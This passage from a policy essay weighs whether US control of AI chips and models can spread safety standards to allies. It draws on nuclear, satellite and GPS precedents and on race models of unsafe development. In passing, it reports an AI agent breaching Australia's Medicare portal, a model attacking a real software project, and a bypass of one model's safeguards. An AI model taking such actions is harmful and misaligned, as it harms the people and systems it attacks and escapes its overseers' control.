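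Miller concludes that Washington should not demand the gold standard, because buyers can go to Russia instead and the United States would then have less influence over them. He thinks Washington can use quiet diplomacy and the threat of sanctions to keep enrichment and reprocessing from spreading.

### Coded locks on weapons in Europe

By the early 1960s, the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some for its own forces and others for allied forces. American officers kept custody of the allied forces' weapons until the president authorised their use. An officer with a key and a guard was a weak barrier to unauthorised use if war seemed imminent.

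On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy decided to fit coded locks to all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, as the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options. The narrowest covered only Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on high alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which covered weapons for both American and allied forces, including those in Britain.

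Wiesner described four possible aims for the locks. They could stop one deranged person from using a weapon, meet the legal and political requirements for American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. He thought the available locks would help greatly against a deranged individual and deter unauthorised use by troops. To defeat a group that had seized a weapon and had time to work on it, engineers would need to add a self-destruct mechanism.

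Larger weapons were to have an electromechanical lock that needed a numerical code. Some bombs would get a simpler combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. For some short-range missiles, crews would keep the plug in a safe that could destroy its contents. Commanders at any level could hold the code, and in an emergency they could give it to the American officer with the weapon. This flexibility made the condition easier for the allies to accept, because they would not lose much readiness.

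Wiesner expected work on the widest option to finish in August 1964. In March 1963 the government gave the programme the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

Britain is a useful comparison because it had both American weapons and its own. Kennedy's order covered the American weapons assigned to British forces. But *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, a 2007 BBC investigation by Jones, reported that the Royal Air Force armed its own bombs with a bicycle lock key until the early days of Tony Blair's government. The British military had resisted civil servants' proposals for coded locks. *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (Schneier, 2007) quotes the BBC's description of a panel that a person could open with a coin, and gives 1998 as the year the practice ended. Britain retired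 its last air-dropped nuclear bombs that year.

Britain relied on guards and procedures to protect its bombs. The defence ministry defended its safeguards when the story came out, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007). Still, the same air force operated under two quite different standards, and the stricter one applied to the weapons a foreign government controlled.

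This is good evidence that a supplier can impose a standard on what it supplies, but also evidence that the standard may not extend to anything else. Britain and the United States had shared weapons designs under an agreement since 1958, yet Britain did not put American-style locks on its own bombs for decades. The United States owned the weapons it locked, so it could lock them without persuading Britain to change its own.

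The closest equivalent in AI is a filter on a model that runs on the developer's servers. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 work in Britain and France whether or not those governments have agreed to a safety standard. They don't affect a model that a British or French company trains itself, or a copy whose user has removed the safeguards.

### Whether the argument works for AI

The United States controls something hard to replace, at least in hardware. Belfield points out that between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of technology with both civilian and nuclear uses, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A chip buyer therefore has fewer suppliers to choose from than a country buying nuclear equipment.

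American leverage over models is weaker. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one, so many users could switch without losing much. A cyber-defence team would lose more, so its government might accept stricter terms to keep access. But the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models gave every ally a reason to value that access less, as in the example where the limit falls from 40 to 20.

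Belfield's case for controlling chips also depends on developers continuing to need more compute to build better models. He says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has since credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Chips still matter a great deal, but a country that could train a dangerous model with fewer of them would have less to lose by refusing a supplier's conditions.

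It is less clear that the US government wants high safety standards abroad. The June 2026 review process and the October incident-reporting rule are real safety measures. But Washington could hardly require Qatar to pass a test that it has neither published nor made compulsory for American companies.

In both nuclear cases, the United States accepted some version of the standard it asked of its allies. Kennedy put locks on weapons for American forces as well as allied ones. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to IAEA inspectors, partly because allies complained that inspections would put their own industries at a disadvantage. If American law required independent testing of frontier models, the United States could more easily ask the same of Qatar or France.

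The argument is weakest on how the United States has used its leverage. The published conditions in the Gulf deals and the American AI Exports Program concern security and trade, and none requires model testing. Cost does not seem to be the reason, since a national testing capacity would cost a small fraction of the price of 100,000 advanced chips. A country that accepts security checks and promises large investments to get chips would probably also accept a modest testing requirement if the United States asked early enough.

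The nuclear precedent suggests that writing such a requirement into law can protect it during negotiations. After 1978, US law required safeguards, so American officials could not simply trade them away for a larger reactor order. The Saudi case shows what can happen when the law leaves terms to negotiators. For AI, a rule requiring independent testing for all large chip exports would bind officials who might otherwise give up testing for another investment pledge.

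Belfield's proposal would go further. To be certified, a country would have to require companies to assess risks before training a frontier model, protect its weights, let auditors see how data centres were using their chips, and submit to independent tests before release. Qatar's QAI could buy its 100,000 chips only if the country had these rules, and an international agency would check that the country enforced them.

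It is harder to judge whether recipients would comply, because nobody has asked them to. The UAE removed Huawei equipment to get American chips, so it will accept demanding conditions when it wants something enough. But American officials can check for Huawei equipment by looking inside a data centre, while it is much harder to check that a model has stayed safe after testing, since someone can fine-tune the weights the next day and weaken the safeguards. AI inspectors would therefore need to return regularly and examine the version in use, whereas nuclear inspectors count material that should stay where its owner declared it.

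Favoured allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea can buy chips from Nvidia without negotiating a quota, and nobody in Washington has publicly threatened to change that if they refuse a safety standard. They depend heavily on American technology, but they would lose nothing by refusing. They cooperate on testing mostly because they want to. The supplier does not need leverage over an ally that already shares its aims, and shared aims may be a better basis for common standards than threats.

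### Whether security conditions are enough

A defender of American policy could reply that this criticism separates security from safety too sharply. Most of the harm governments fear from frontier models involves misuse. If a criminal gang steals a model's weights, it can remove the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Good locks, staff vetting and customer checks prevent this, so they make the public safer even if nobody has tested the model.

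This reply is right about theft. Belfield cites work by the research organisation RAND that defines five levels of security for AI companies, and he reported in 2024 that none had reached the third. Companies below that level could not be confident of stopping cybercrime groups or dishonest employees, let alone a capable foreign state. If Gulf data centres are to hold the weights of American models, protecting those weights is important for safety. The coded locks of 1962 also served both purposes, protecting weapons from thieves and restraining the troops who were supposed to have them.

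But many of the harms that worry governments can happen without a theft. OpenAI itself was running the agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, and Moonshot gave away the weights of Kimi K3. Customer checks might stop a Chinese military company from renting QAI's chips, but they would not reveal what QAI's own engineers had built.

Security conditions could still make a later safety standard easier to enforce. The Qatar deal already lets BIS monitor the data centres, and a government with inspectors, customer records and logs of who uses the chips could also ask about large training runs. Nuclear safeguards developed in roughly this way, from checks on particular exports to a 1978 requirement covering a buyer's entire programme. But that took more than twenty years, and the Qatar deal authorises chip exports only through 2028. If Washington wants to add model testing,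 it has the most leverage before it approves the remaining deliveries.

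## The argument that fewer developers means safer development

Allies' dependence on American AI might make AI safer even if the United States asked for nothing in return. A developer that fears losing its lead has a reason to cut testing short and release early. If Britain, France and Japan use American models instead of building their own, the leading developers have fewer rivals and can be more cautious. Safety researchers would also get more time. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they use each generation of AI in their work, so if new generations arrive twice as fast, they have half as long with each.

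The argument holds only if an allied developer would be strong enough to make the leading developers rush, and if relying on those leading developers doesn't create a greater danger.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known mathematical version of this argument. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

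A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a less able team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.5. The winning team's AI has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At zero enmity a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

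Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. Its loss is ε/n, the added chance that it wins and causes a disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives:

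s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the safety level. With μ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the risk is 50 percent. Five teams choose one fifth, so the risk is 80 percent. Halving the enmity would cut the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. For the same values, their formulas give these risks:

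| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds risk because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks with safety. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but how careful it is depends on its lead. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1.

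Adding teams can make development safer. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ, the relative importance of capability, at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is about 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

### Laggards that wait and laggards that gamble

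The teams in that race make a single choice, whereas *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn as they go. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning, but also carries the highest chance of a disaster that harms both.

A laggard waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile. If it is capable and very hostile, it cuts corners because it has little other chance of winning, and the leader may then hurry to finish first. In that case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. Greater hostility never lowers the risk. In the paper's example of low hostility, Britain, as an ally, would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, whereas Russia might.

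In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simpler race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. In later exploratory analysis, players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. This is only weak evidence that developers who fall behind take more risks, because the players were not companies and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

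Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model, so the weaker side sometimes wins. They call a race more "decisive" if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety improves a state's chances more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In the main example, public knowledge is safer until a state can improve its odds of winning from even to about 1.8 to 1 by giving up a tenth of full safety. Beyond that point, secrecy is safer.

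One case in the paper shows the danger of secrecy. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster. This fits AI better, since a model doesn't have to be the best to do harm. Each side then benefits less from its own caution. At maximum enmity, if both sides' precautions count equally, each may choose only half as much safety as it otherwise would. An allied developer could therefore add danger without ever challenging the leaders.

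### When sharing safety knowledge backfires

A supplier might try to make an ally's programme safer by sharing its safety knowledge. Stafford and colleagues found that this can raise the risk, because people use a dangerous technology more once it is somewhat safer.

In their low-enmity example, both states can hold back from full-power deployment when each such deployment has more than a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, but both always deploy at full power when that chance is below about 17 percent. A discovery that cut the risk per deployment from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, while one that cut it almost to zero would make a disaster less likely. This problem is worse between friendly states, because they may be holding back only because of the danger. Bitter rivals may already be deploying at full power, in which case any reduction in risk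 helps.

This is a reason to share large safety advances freely and to think harder before sharing small ones, at least with a country that has a powerful system of its own to deploy. It matters less for an ally that only uses American models, because that ally has no system of its own to race with. Training know-how is riskier to share than testing methods, because it can make a laggard that would have given up capable enough to gamble.

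A leader can also share technology in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) found that when the rewards for winning are high, such a bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. A leader that is far ahead doesn't need a deal. Cash payments can fail because the leader stops paying once the laggard has fallen too far behind to resume the race. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to do so. An ally that gives up its ability to build frontier models also gives up that threat, so it has to rely on the supplier's goodwill or other leverage.

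### Whether an allied developer would hurry the leaders

Most sovereign programmes are too far behind to affect the leaders' pace much. If everyone knows that the two best teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. An ally that enters with a capability of 0.5 doesn't change that level, because the leader responds only to the second-best team, but an ally that enters at 0.9 reduces it to 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams added risk partly because any new team was as likely as the others to be the best, which is not true of the national programmes in South Korea or India.

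A trailing developer has more influence if luck can help it win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies equally equipped companies competing for a commercial prize during very fast AI progress. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. The 75 percent figure is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between the figures are more informative than the figures themselves.

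Gan's formulas can also give a rough estimate of a weaker newcomer's effect. The consortium behind South Korea's A.X K1 had about a thousandth of OpenAI's compute. If three leaders finished in 18 months, a developer with a thousandth of their compute would need about 70 months, assuming that everyone's compute grew at the same rate and that the developer could not copy the leaders' ideas. Each leader's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3 to 33.1 percent. An allied project with 500,000 Nvidia H100s, a bit under a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, would lower each leader's chance to 28 percent, which is almost two-thirds of the drop that a fourth equal rival would cause.

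The leading developers would have many rivals even without any from allied countries. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI compete in the United States, and Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai compete in China. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on the same day in September 2026. In the simplest version of the Armstrong race, with μ and enmity at 1, removing a ninth equal team lowers the risk only from 89 to 87.5 percent, while removing one of three lowers it from 67 to 50 percent. The argument would therefore have been stronger when there were fewer developers.

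Dependence could even speed up the race, because allies that stop competing become customers, which makes the prize bigger. In Gan's scenario, the prize gives companies much of their reason to hurry. A company accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the danger by a certain amount, and a bigger prize raises that amount. If allied customers made up a third of the prize and bought from their own developers instead, the required reduction would be about 18 percent smaller, all else equal, and the American companies would have less reason to race.

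*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising the more safety-conscious developers does not reliably improve safety unless they are much more careful than their competitors. This weakens the argument that an allied developer would improve safety by being more careful than the leaders and setting a good example.

### Fewer governments instead of fewer companies

The number of governments involved may matter more than the number of companies. In Gan's scenario, a common rule on how much compute companies devote to research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent without reducing the number of companies. A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less, because its rivals only partly follow. If every leading developer outside China is American, Congress can bind them all with one law, whereas a French developer would be harder for it to bind.

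The argument is strongest in this form, but it depends on Washington using that power. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. Gan notes that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. It doesn't cover Chinese developers, and a strict American rule might be hard to sustain if they continued development.

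Companies might slow down without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If getting ahead of safety research is only slightly dangerous, the firms race. At intermediate danger they may either race or hold back, and at high danger racing is no longer in their interest. When they hold back, the leader pauses and the follower keeps going until it catches up, so the firms can hold back even if one is well behind.

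Firms find it harder to slow development if they can hide their progress from each other, since one could build a large lead before its rivals notice. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower frontier development in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, but each company would need to know what the others were doing in private. Outside testers could help provide that information, including testers from allied countries that build no frontier models.

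### One supplier as a single point of failure

Reducing the number of developers also concentrates the consequences of a failure. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance in a given year of a failure that makes its models unusable or unsafe. If all allied hospitals use one supplier, the chance that they all lose their models is 5 percent. If they split evenly between two suppliers that fail independently, that chance falls to 0.25 percent, though the chance that half of them lose their models is 9.5 percent. The average loss is the same, but with two suppliers it is much less likely that every hospital loses its models and none can help the others.

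Two American suppliers rely on many of the same chips and cloud companies, and one government can cut off both, so the chance of losing both is higher than the 0.25 percent it would be if they were fully independent.

Concentration has one safety advantage. Although a way around a widely used model's safeguards works in every country, the developer can also fix it for every country. When Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 in June, it could protect every user at once. If ten governments had each adapted an open-weight model, each would have had to repair its own copy.

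Race models mostly leave out the danger that a developer without rivals may still be careless or overconfident, or fail to understand its own model. In the Armstrong race, a team without rivals has no reason to cut corners, and complete safety means that no disaster can happen. An ally can guard against some of these failures without joining the race. For example, AISI detected Mythos 5's attack on a real software project even though the British government had no frontier model of its own.

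### Which results hold up

The result about enmity is the most robust. The three models, by Armstrong, Stafford, Emery-Xu and their respective colleagues, make different assumptions, but in all of them more enmity either raises the risk or leaves it the same. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would therefore probably improve safety more than persuading South Korea to stop training models.

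The claim that fewer developers are safer is less robust. It holds in the simplest race and in Gan's main scenario. When Gan also gave each developer a fixed risk of its own, adding developers could make each one slow down, but the total risk still rose in every case up to five developers. With private information, however, adding developers can make development safer, and with public information, a developer far behind has no effect on the leader.

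Most of the numbers depend on things nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify. Gan chose a value for the advantage of arriving early that would make three companies race at the assumed speed. Researchers also lack a good estimate of how much time a developer saves by skimping on safety. If it saves very little, even fierce competition need not make models much more dangerous, and an ally would gain almost no safety by giving up its programme.

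## The argument that dependence drives allies away from common standards

An ally without its own frontier programme doesn't have to keep buying from the United States. It can go to Mistral or download a Chinese model, and then any safety conditions attached to American models no longer reach it. Critics of American policy argue that dependence tends to produce this result:

1. A supplier can withhold from dependent allies at little cost to itself, so sooner or later it does.
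2. Withholding, or the fear of it, makes allies build their own systems or buy elsewhere.
3. What they turn to is outside the common safety standard.
4. The standard then covers less of what people use, and it weakens.

The United States has withheld nuclear secrets, reactor fuel and satellite parts from its allies, and it kept the power to withhold satellite navigation.

### Britain's bomb

British scientists helped build the American atomic bomb. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use it against a third country without the other's consent. This gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb, a far stronger joint rule than any that allies have agreed on for AI.

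President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It barred officials from sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the secret wartime agreements with Britain. Brien McMahon, the senator behind the Act, later told Churchill that it would not have passed if Congress had seen the Quebec agreement.

A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb. The government had spent about £100 million on it by the time Churchill returned to office in 1951, mostly without Parliament's knowledge. Britain tested the bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

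The McMahon Act probably made the British bomb slower and more expensive to build, but it's less clear that the Act caused Britain to build it. Ministers had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, eight months before Truman signed the Act, and they wanted Britain to remain a great power. Full nuclear sharing did not resume until 1958.

The joint veto ended well before the British test. Two senior senators learned of it in 1947 and insisted that it be removed. Britain needed American economic aid and gave up the veto in January 1948, in a deal that also let the two countries exchange information in nine areas, including health and safety. The common standard on using the bomb therefore ended because Britain was too dependent to defend it, a process that weakens standards faster than the one the critics describe.

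### Reactor fuel after 1974

In the early 1970s the United States enriched nearly all the reactor fuel sold outside the Soviet bloc. In July 1974 its Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new contracts because existing orders had filled its three plants. It also told the owners of several dozen planned foreign reactors that their contracts were only conditional. Washington took these steps because it had run short of capacity while officials argued over whether private companies should build the next plant, not to punish anyone.

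Europeans had already begun preparing alternatives. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through a company, Urenco, and France had founded a second group, Eurodif, with Italy, Belgium and Spain in 1973. The American decision gave both customers. Eurodif's plant in southern France started production in 1979. France built four reactors next to it to supply its electricity, and the plant used the output of up to three. By the mid-1980s the American share of the market had fallen to about half.

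American influence over safeguards also fell. Two of the reactors with conditional contracts were in Brazil, which agreed in June 1975 to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. American officials objected to Brazil getting that technology but could not stop the sale.

India is an even clearer case. The United States had supplied fuel for India's power station at Tarapur, but the 1978 American law allowed it to continue only if India accepted inspections at all its nuclear facilities. India refused, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, with inspections at Tarapur alone. India kept its reactors running and never met the stricter standard.

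The allies also became harder to pressure. The 1978 law required American officials to renegotiate their nuclear agreement with the European Community to get more control over reprocessing. The Europeans, who could now enrich their own fuel, resisted, and American presidents extended the old terms each year until a new agreement took effect in 1996.

However, the new suppliers also attached conditions to their sales. West Germany required international inspections of everything it sold to Brazil and of anything Brazil built with the same know-how. Brazil's later secret enrichment programme relied on other technology. Once several countries could supply nuclear technology, they had a reason to agree on rules so that none of them lost sales by being strict. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began meeting in 1975, after India's first nuclear test, and published common guidelines in 1978.

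Those guidelines stayed weaker than the American law until 1992, so for 14 years a country could get softer terms by choosing a different supplier. The eventual rule was more robust, though, because a buyer could no longer avoid it by switching from an American supplier to a French or German one.

### Satellites free of American parts

In March 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's list of weapons. Congress had ordered the change after American companies helped China investigate a failed rocket launch, and legislators feared the advice would improve Chinese missiles.

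The weapons rules apply to any product that contains a controlled part. If a French company put one controlled American component in a satellite, it needed American permission to export the whole satellite, and the United States would not permit a launch from China. The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, therefore designed a version that it sold as free of controlled American parts. A Chinese rocket launched one of these satellites, Chinasat 6B, in July 2007. The European Space Agency also began paying European companies in 2004 to develop substitutes for American components.

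The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from about 63 percent in the late 1990s to a little over 40 percent in the mid-2000s, according to industry figures. Alcatel roughly doubled its share to more than 20 percent between 1998 and 2004.

How much of this the export rules caused is disputed. The late 1990s were unusually good years for American manufacturers, who were building dozens of satellites for the phone networks Iridium and Globalstar. Iridium went bankrupt in August 1999, and demand for communications satellites fell after the dot-com crash, so the American share would probably have dropped anyway. In a 2007 survey for the US Air Force and the Commerce Department, American space companies blamed the controls for about $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, but they wanted looser rules and so had reason to give a high estimate.

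Avoiding controlled US parts was also harder than it looked. American investigators found that the satellites supposedly free of them did contain some, which a US company, Aeroflex, had wrongly classified. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty in 2013, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line. By then Congress had allowed the government to loosen the rules. Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce list in November 2014, though the ban on Chinese launches remained.

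The satellite rules were a security condition, not a safety one, but the case is relevant to AI because American jurisdiction over advanced chips works in a similar way. It extends to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. An ally could avoid it only by replacing the chips, which no ally can currently do at the frontier.

### Galileo and the agreement of 2004

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so an ordinary receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. It never singled out an ally, but European governments knew that aircraft, ships and power grids were coming to depend on a signal that a foreign military could degrade, and the European Commission proposed a separate system, Galileo, in 1999.

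In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, objected to Galileo in a letter to European defence ministers, citing the risk that it would interfere with military GPS signals. President Jacques Chirac of France warned the same month that without Galileo Europeans risked becoming American vassals. The EU approved the project in March 2002, expecting to spend a little over €3 billion and start service in 2008. Service began in December 2016, and by 2020 the cost had passed €10 billion.

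Woodward and Rogoyski treat satellite navigation as a close parallel to frontier AI. They argue that when one state controls a capability, even its friends duplicate it, because they can never fully believe its assurances. They put the combined cost of Galileo, Russia's revived GLONASS and China's BeiDou at tens of billions of dollars. Russia and China are poor evidence of how allies behave, since a rival of the United States would want its own military navigation anyway. Galileo is better evidence, although European governments also wanted the jobs and the technology.

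The settlement between the United States and the EU over Galileo is the best counterexample to the critics' argument. The Pentagon wanted to be able to jam other navigation signals in a war zone while its own forces kept using a new military GPS signal. Galileo's planned signal for government users overlapped with that GPS signal, so jamming one would have jammed the other. Under the settlement, reached in June 2004, the EU moved its government signal, and both sides agreed to a common design for their open civilian signals, which they refined in 2007.

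Civilian users benefited greatly from this. A receiver normally needs signals from four satellites to find its position. In a narrow street it might pick up only three from GPS and three from Galileo, which is too few from either system alone, but with compatible signals it can use all six.

Europe and the United States agreed on a common standard after Europe decided to develop Galileo rather than keep depending on GPS. Europe probably could not have got the same agreement as a mere user of GPS, because it would have had no signal of its own to move. In the terms of the leverage inequality, Galileo gave Europe something to offer and a better alternative, which reduced what Washington could demand.

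Europe got the agreement with only a funded and believable plan for its own system. It signed 18 months before its first test satellite reached orbit and more than 12 years before Galileo entered service. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would be unable to blur the civilian signal, so users who had never left GPS also got a more reliable supplier.

### Why the supplier withheld

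In each of these cases, Washington withheld something for reasons other than an ally's dependence. Congress wanted to keep the bomb secret in 1946, the fuel plants had no spare capacity in 1974, the satellite rules were aimed at China, and the military blurred GPS to deny accuracy to enemies. The allies' dependence mattered because they had little means of making Washington consider how its decisions affected them.

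The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models fits this pattern. Officials were worried about a way round the safeguards, and perhaps about China, but allied hospitals lost access along with everyone else. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, describes a similar mistake in 2013. He was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, and people in other countries concluded that it applied to them.

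A supplier that harms allies by accident may be easier to deal with than one that does it on purpose, because an agreed procedure could remind officials to consult allies first. But accidental harm is harder for allies to predict. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the US government has published no standard for which test results lead to which restrictions. He distinguishes between restricting a model because it adds to what attackers can already do and restricting it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Nearly every frontier model has some dangerous ability, so an ally that doesn't know which approach Washington takes cannot tell whether to expect a cut-off once a decade or several times a year.

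### What allies have done since June 2026

AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists calls for AI sovereignty from politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source* (Lellouche, 2026) reports that President Macron closed a Paris technology fair that week by urging Europeans to prefer European technology. According to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026), Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other groups pledged on 2 December to speed up European AI development, with projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year. The pledge is a statement of intent, and it is too early to know how many models it will produce.

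Sellers reacted faster than buyers. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that none of this was a coincidence. They may be right about the timing of the releases and the advertising, but Z.ai must have started training its model long before the order.

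They also cite national models in Singapore and the UAE that build on Qwen. Both countries had released such models by the end of 2025, before the June order, so the models are evidence that governments will use Chinese weights, but not that the order drove them to it.

OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. But most of that increase came before June. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models very easily, so their choices are a poor guide to what a health ministry will do.

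Price explains much of the shift to Chinese models. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that GLM-5.2 scored within a percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one test of agents at roughly a fifth of the cost, and that use of Chinese models had surged as businesses tried to save money. A company that switches to save money might have done so even without Washington's letter to Anthropic.

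Large European companies were already using AI from several suppliers. 商傳媒's *美國AI管制催化歐洲企業轉向多角化佈局 防範供應鏈風險* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports, covers what executives said at the Paris fair a few days after the order. Siemens was using DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European models. Renault worked with Google, Microsoft and Mistral and also used DeepSeek. An executive at Orange, the French telecoms company, compared running a Chinese model on the company's own machines to buying a painting in China and taking it home. Orange also said the order showed why Europe needed AI services that nobody else could switch off. The fear of a cut-off was real, but it added to the reasons these companies already had for using several suppliers.

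Mistral's growth also predates the June order. Its annualised revenue reached $400 million in early 2026, about twenty times the figure a year earlier, according to TIME (2026). Its customers included several European governments attracted by a supplier closer to home. To show that the order accelerated this growth, one would need to compare Mistral's sales in the second half of the year with its existing trend.

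The clearest government decision to reduce dependence on an American supplier concerned data-analysis software, not frontier models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, and that its German counterpart had also changed supplier. Both agencies work closely with the United States, but they decided that some of their most sensitive work should not depend on an American company.

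Other European officials sought closer ties with Anthropic. In early June, days before the order, the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency. After the order, Austria urged the EU to look into hosting Anthropic in Europe (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Hosting the servers would not obviously help, since Anthropic, as an American company, would still have to obey US orders. But Austria would not have proposed it if it had decided to stop relying on Anthropic.

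On this evidence, the June order strengthened an existing move towards using several suppliers. Nobody seems to have documented an allied government dropping an American frontier model for a Chinese or European one because of the order.

### Whether it is too early to tell

The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argued in *Fable of the Mythos Saga* (July 2026) that ad hoc American controls on models could help China. As Woodward and Rogoyski use the argument, unexplained restrictions create uncertainty and push users towards rival suppliers. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, forecast more modestly in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". The Peterson analysis also warned that Beijing might stop the release of new weights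 if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

One objection is that Fable 5 was unavailable for only 18 days. It then came back to users everywhere, and Commerce has not sent a similar order since. The German Marshall Fund found that trust between European and American cyber-defence specialists held up, thanks to years of joint work. If the order was a one-off, an ally that spent billions to avoid a repeat would be wasting its money.

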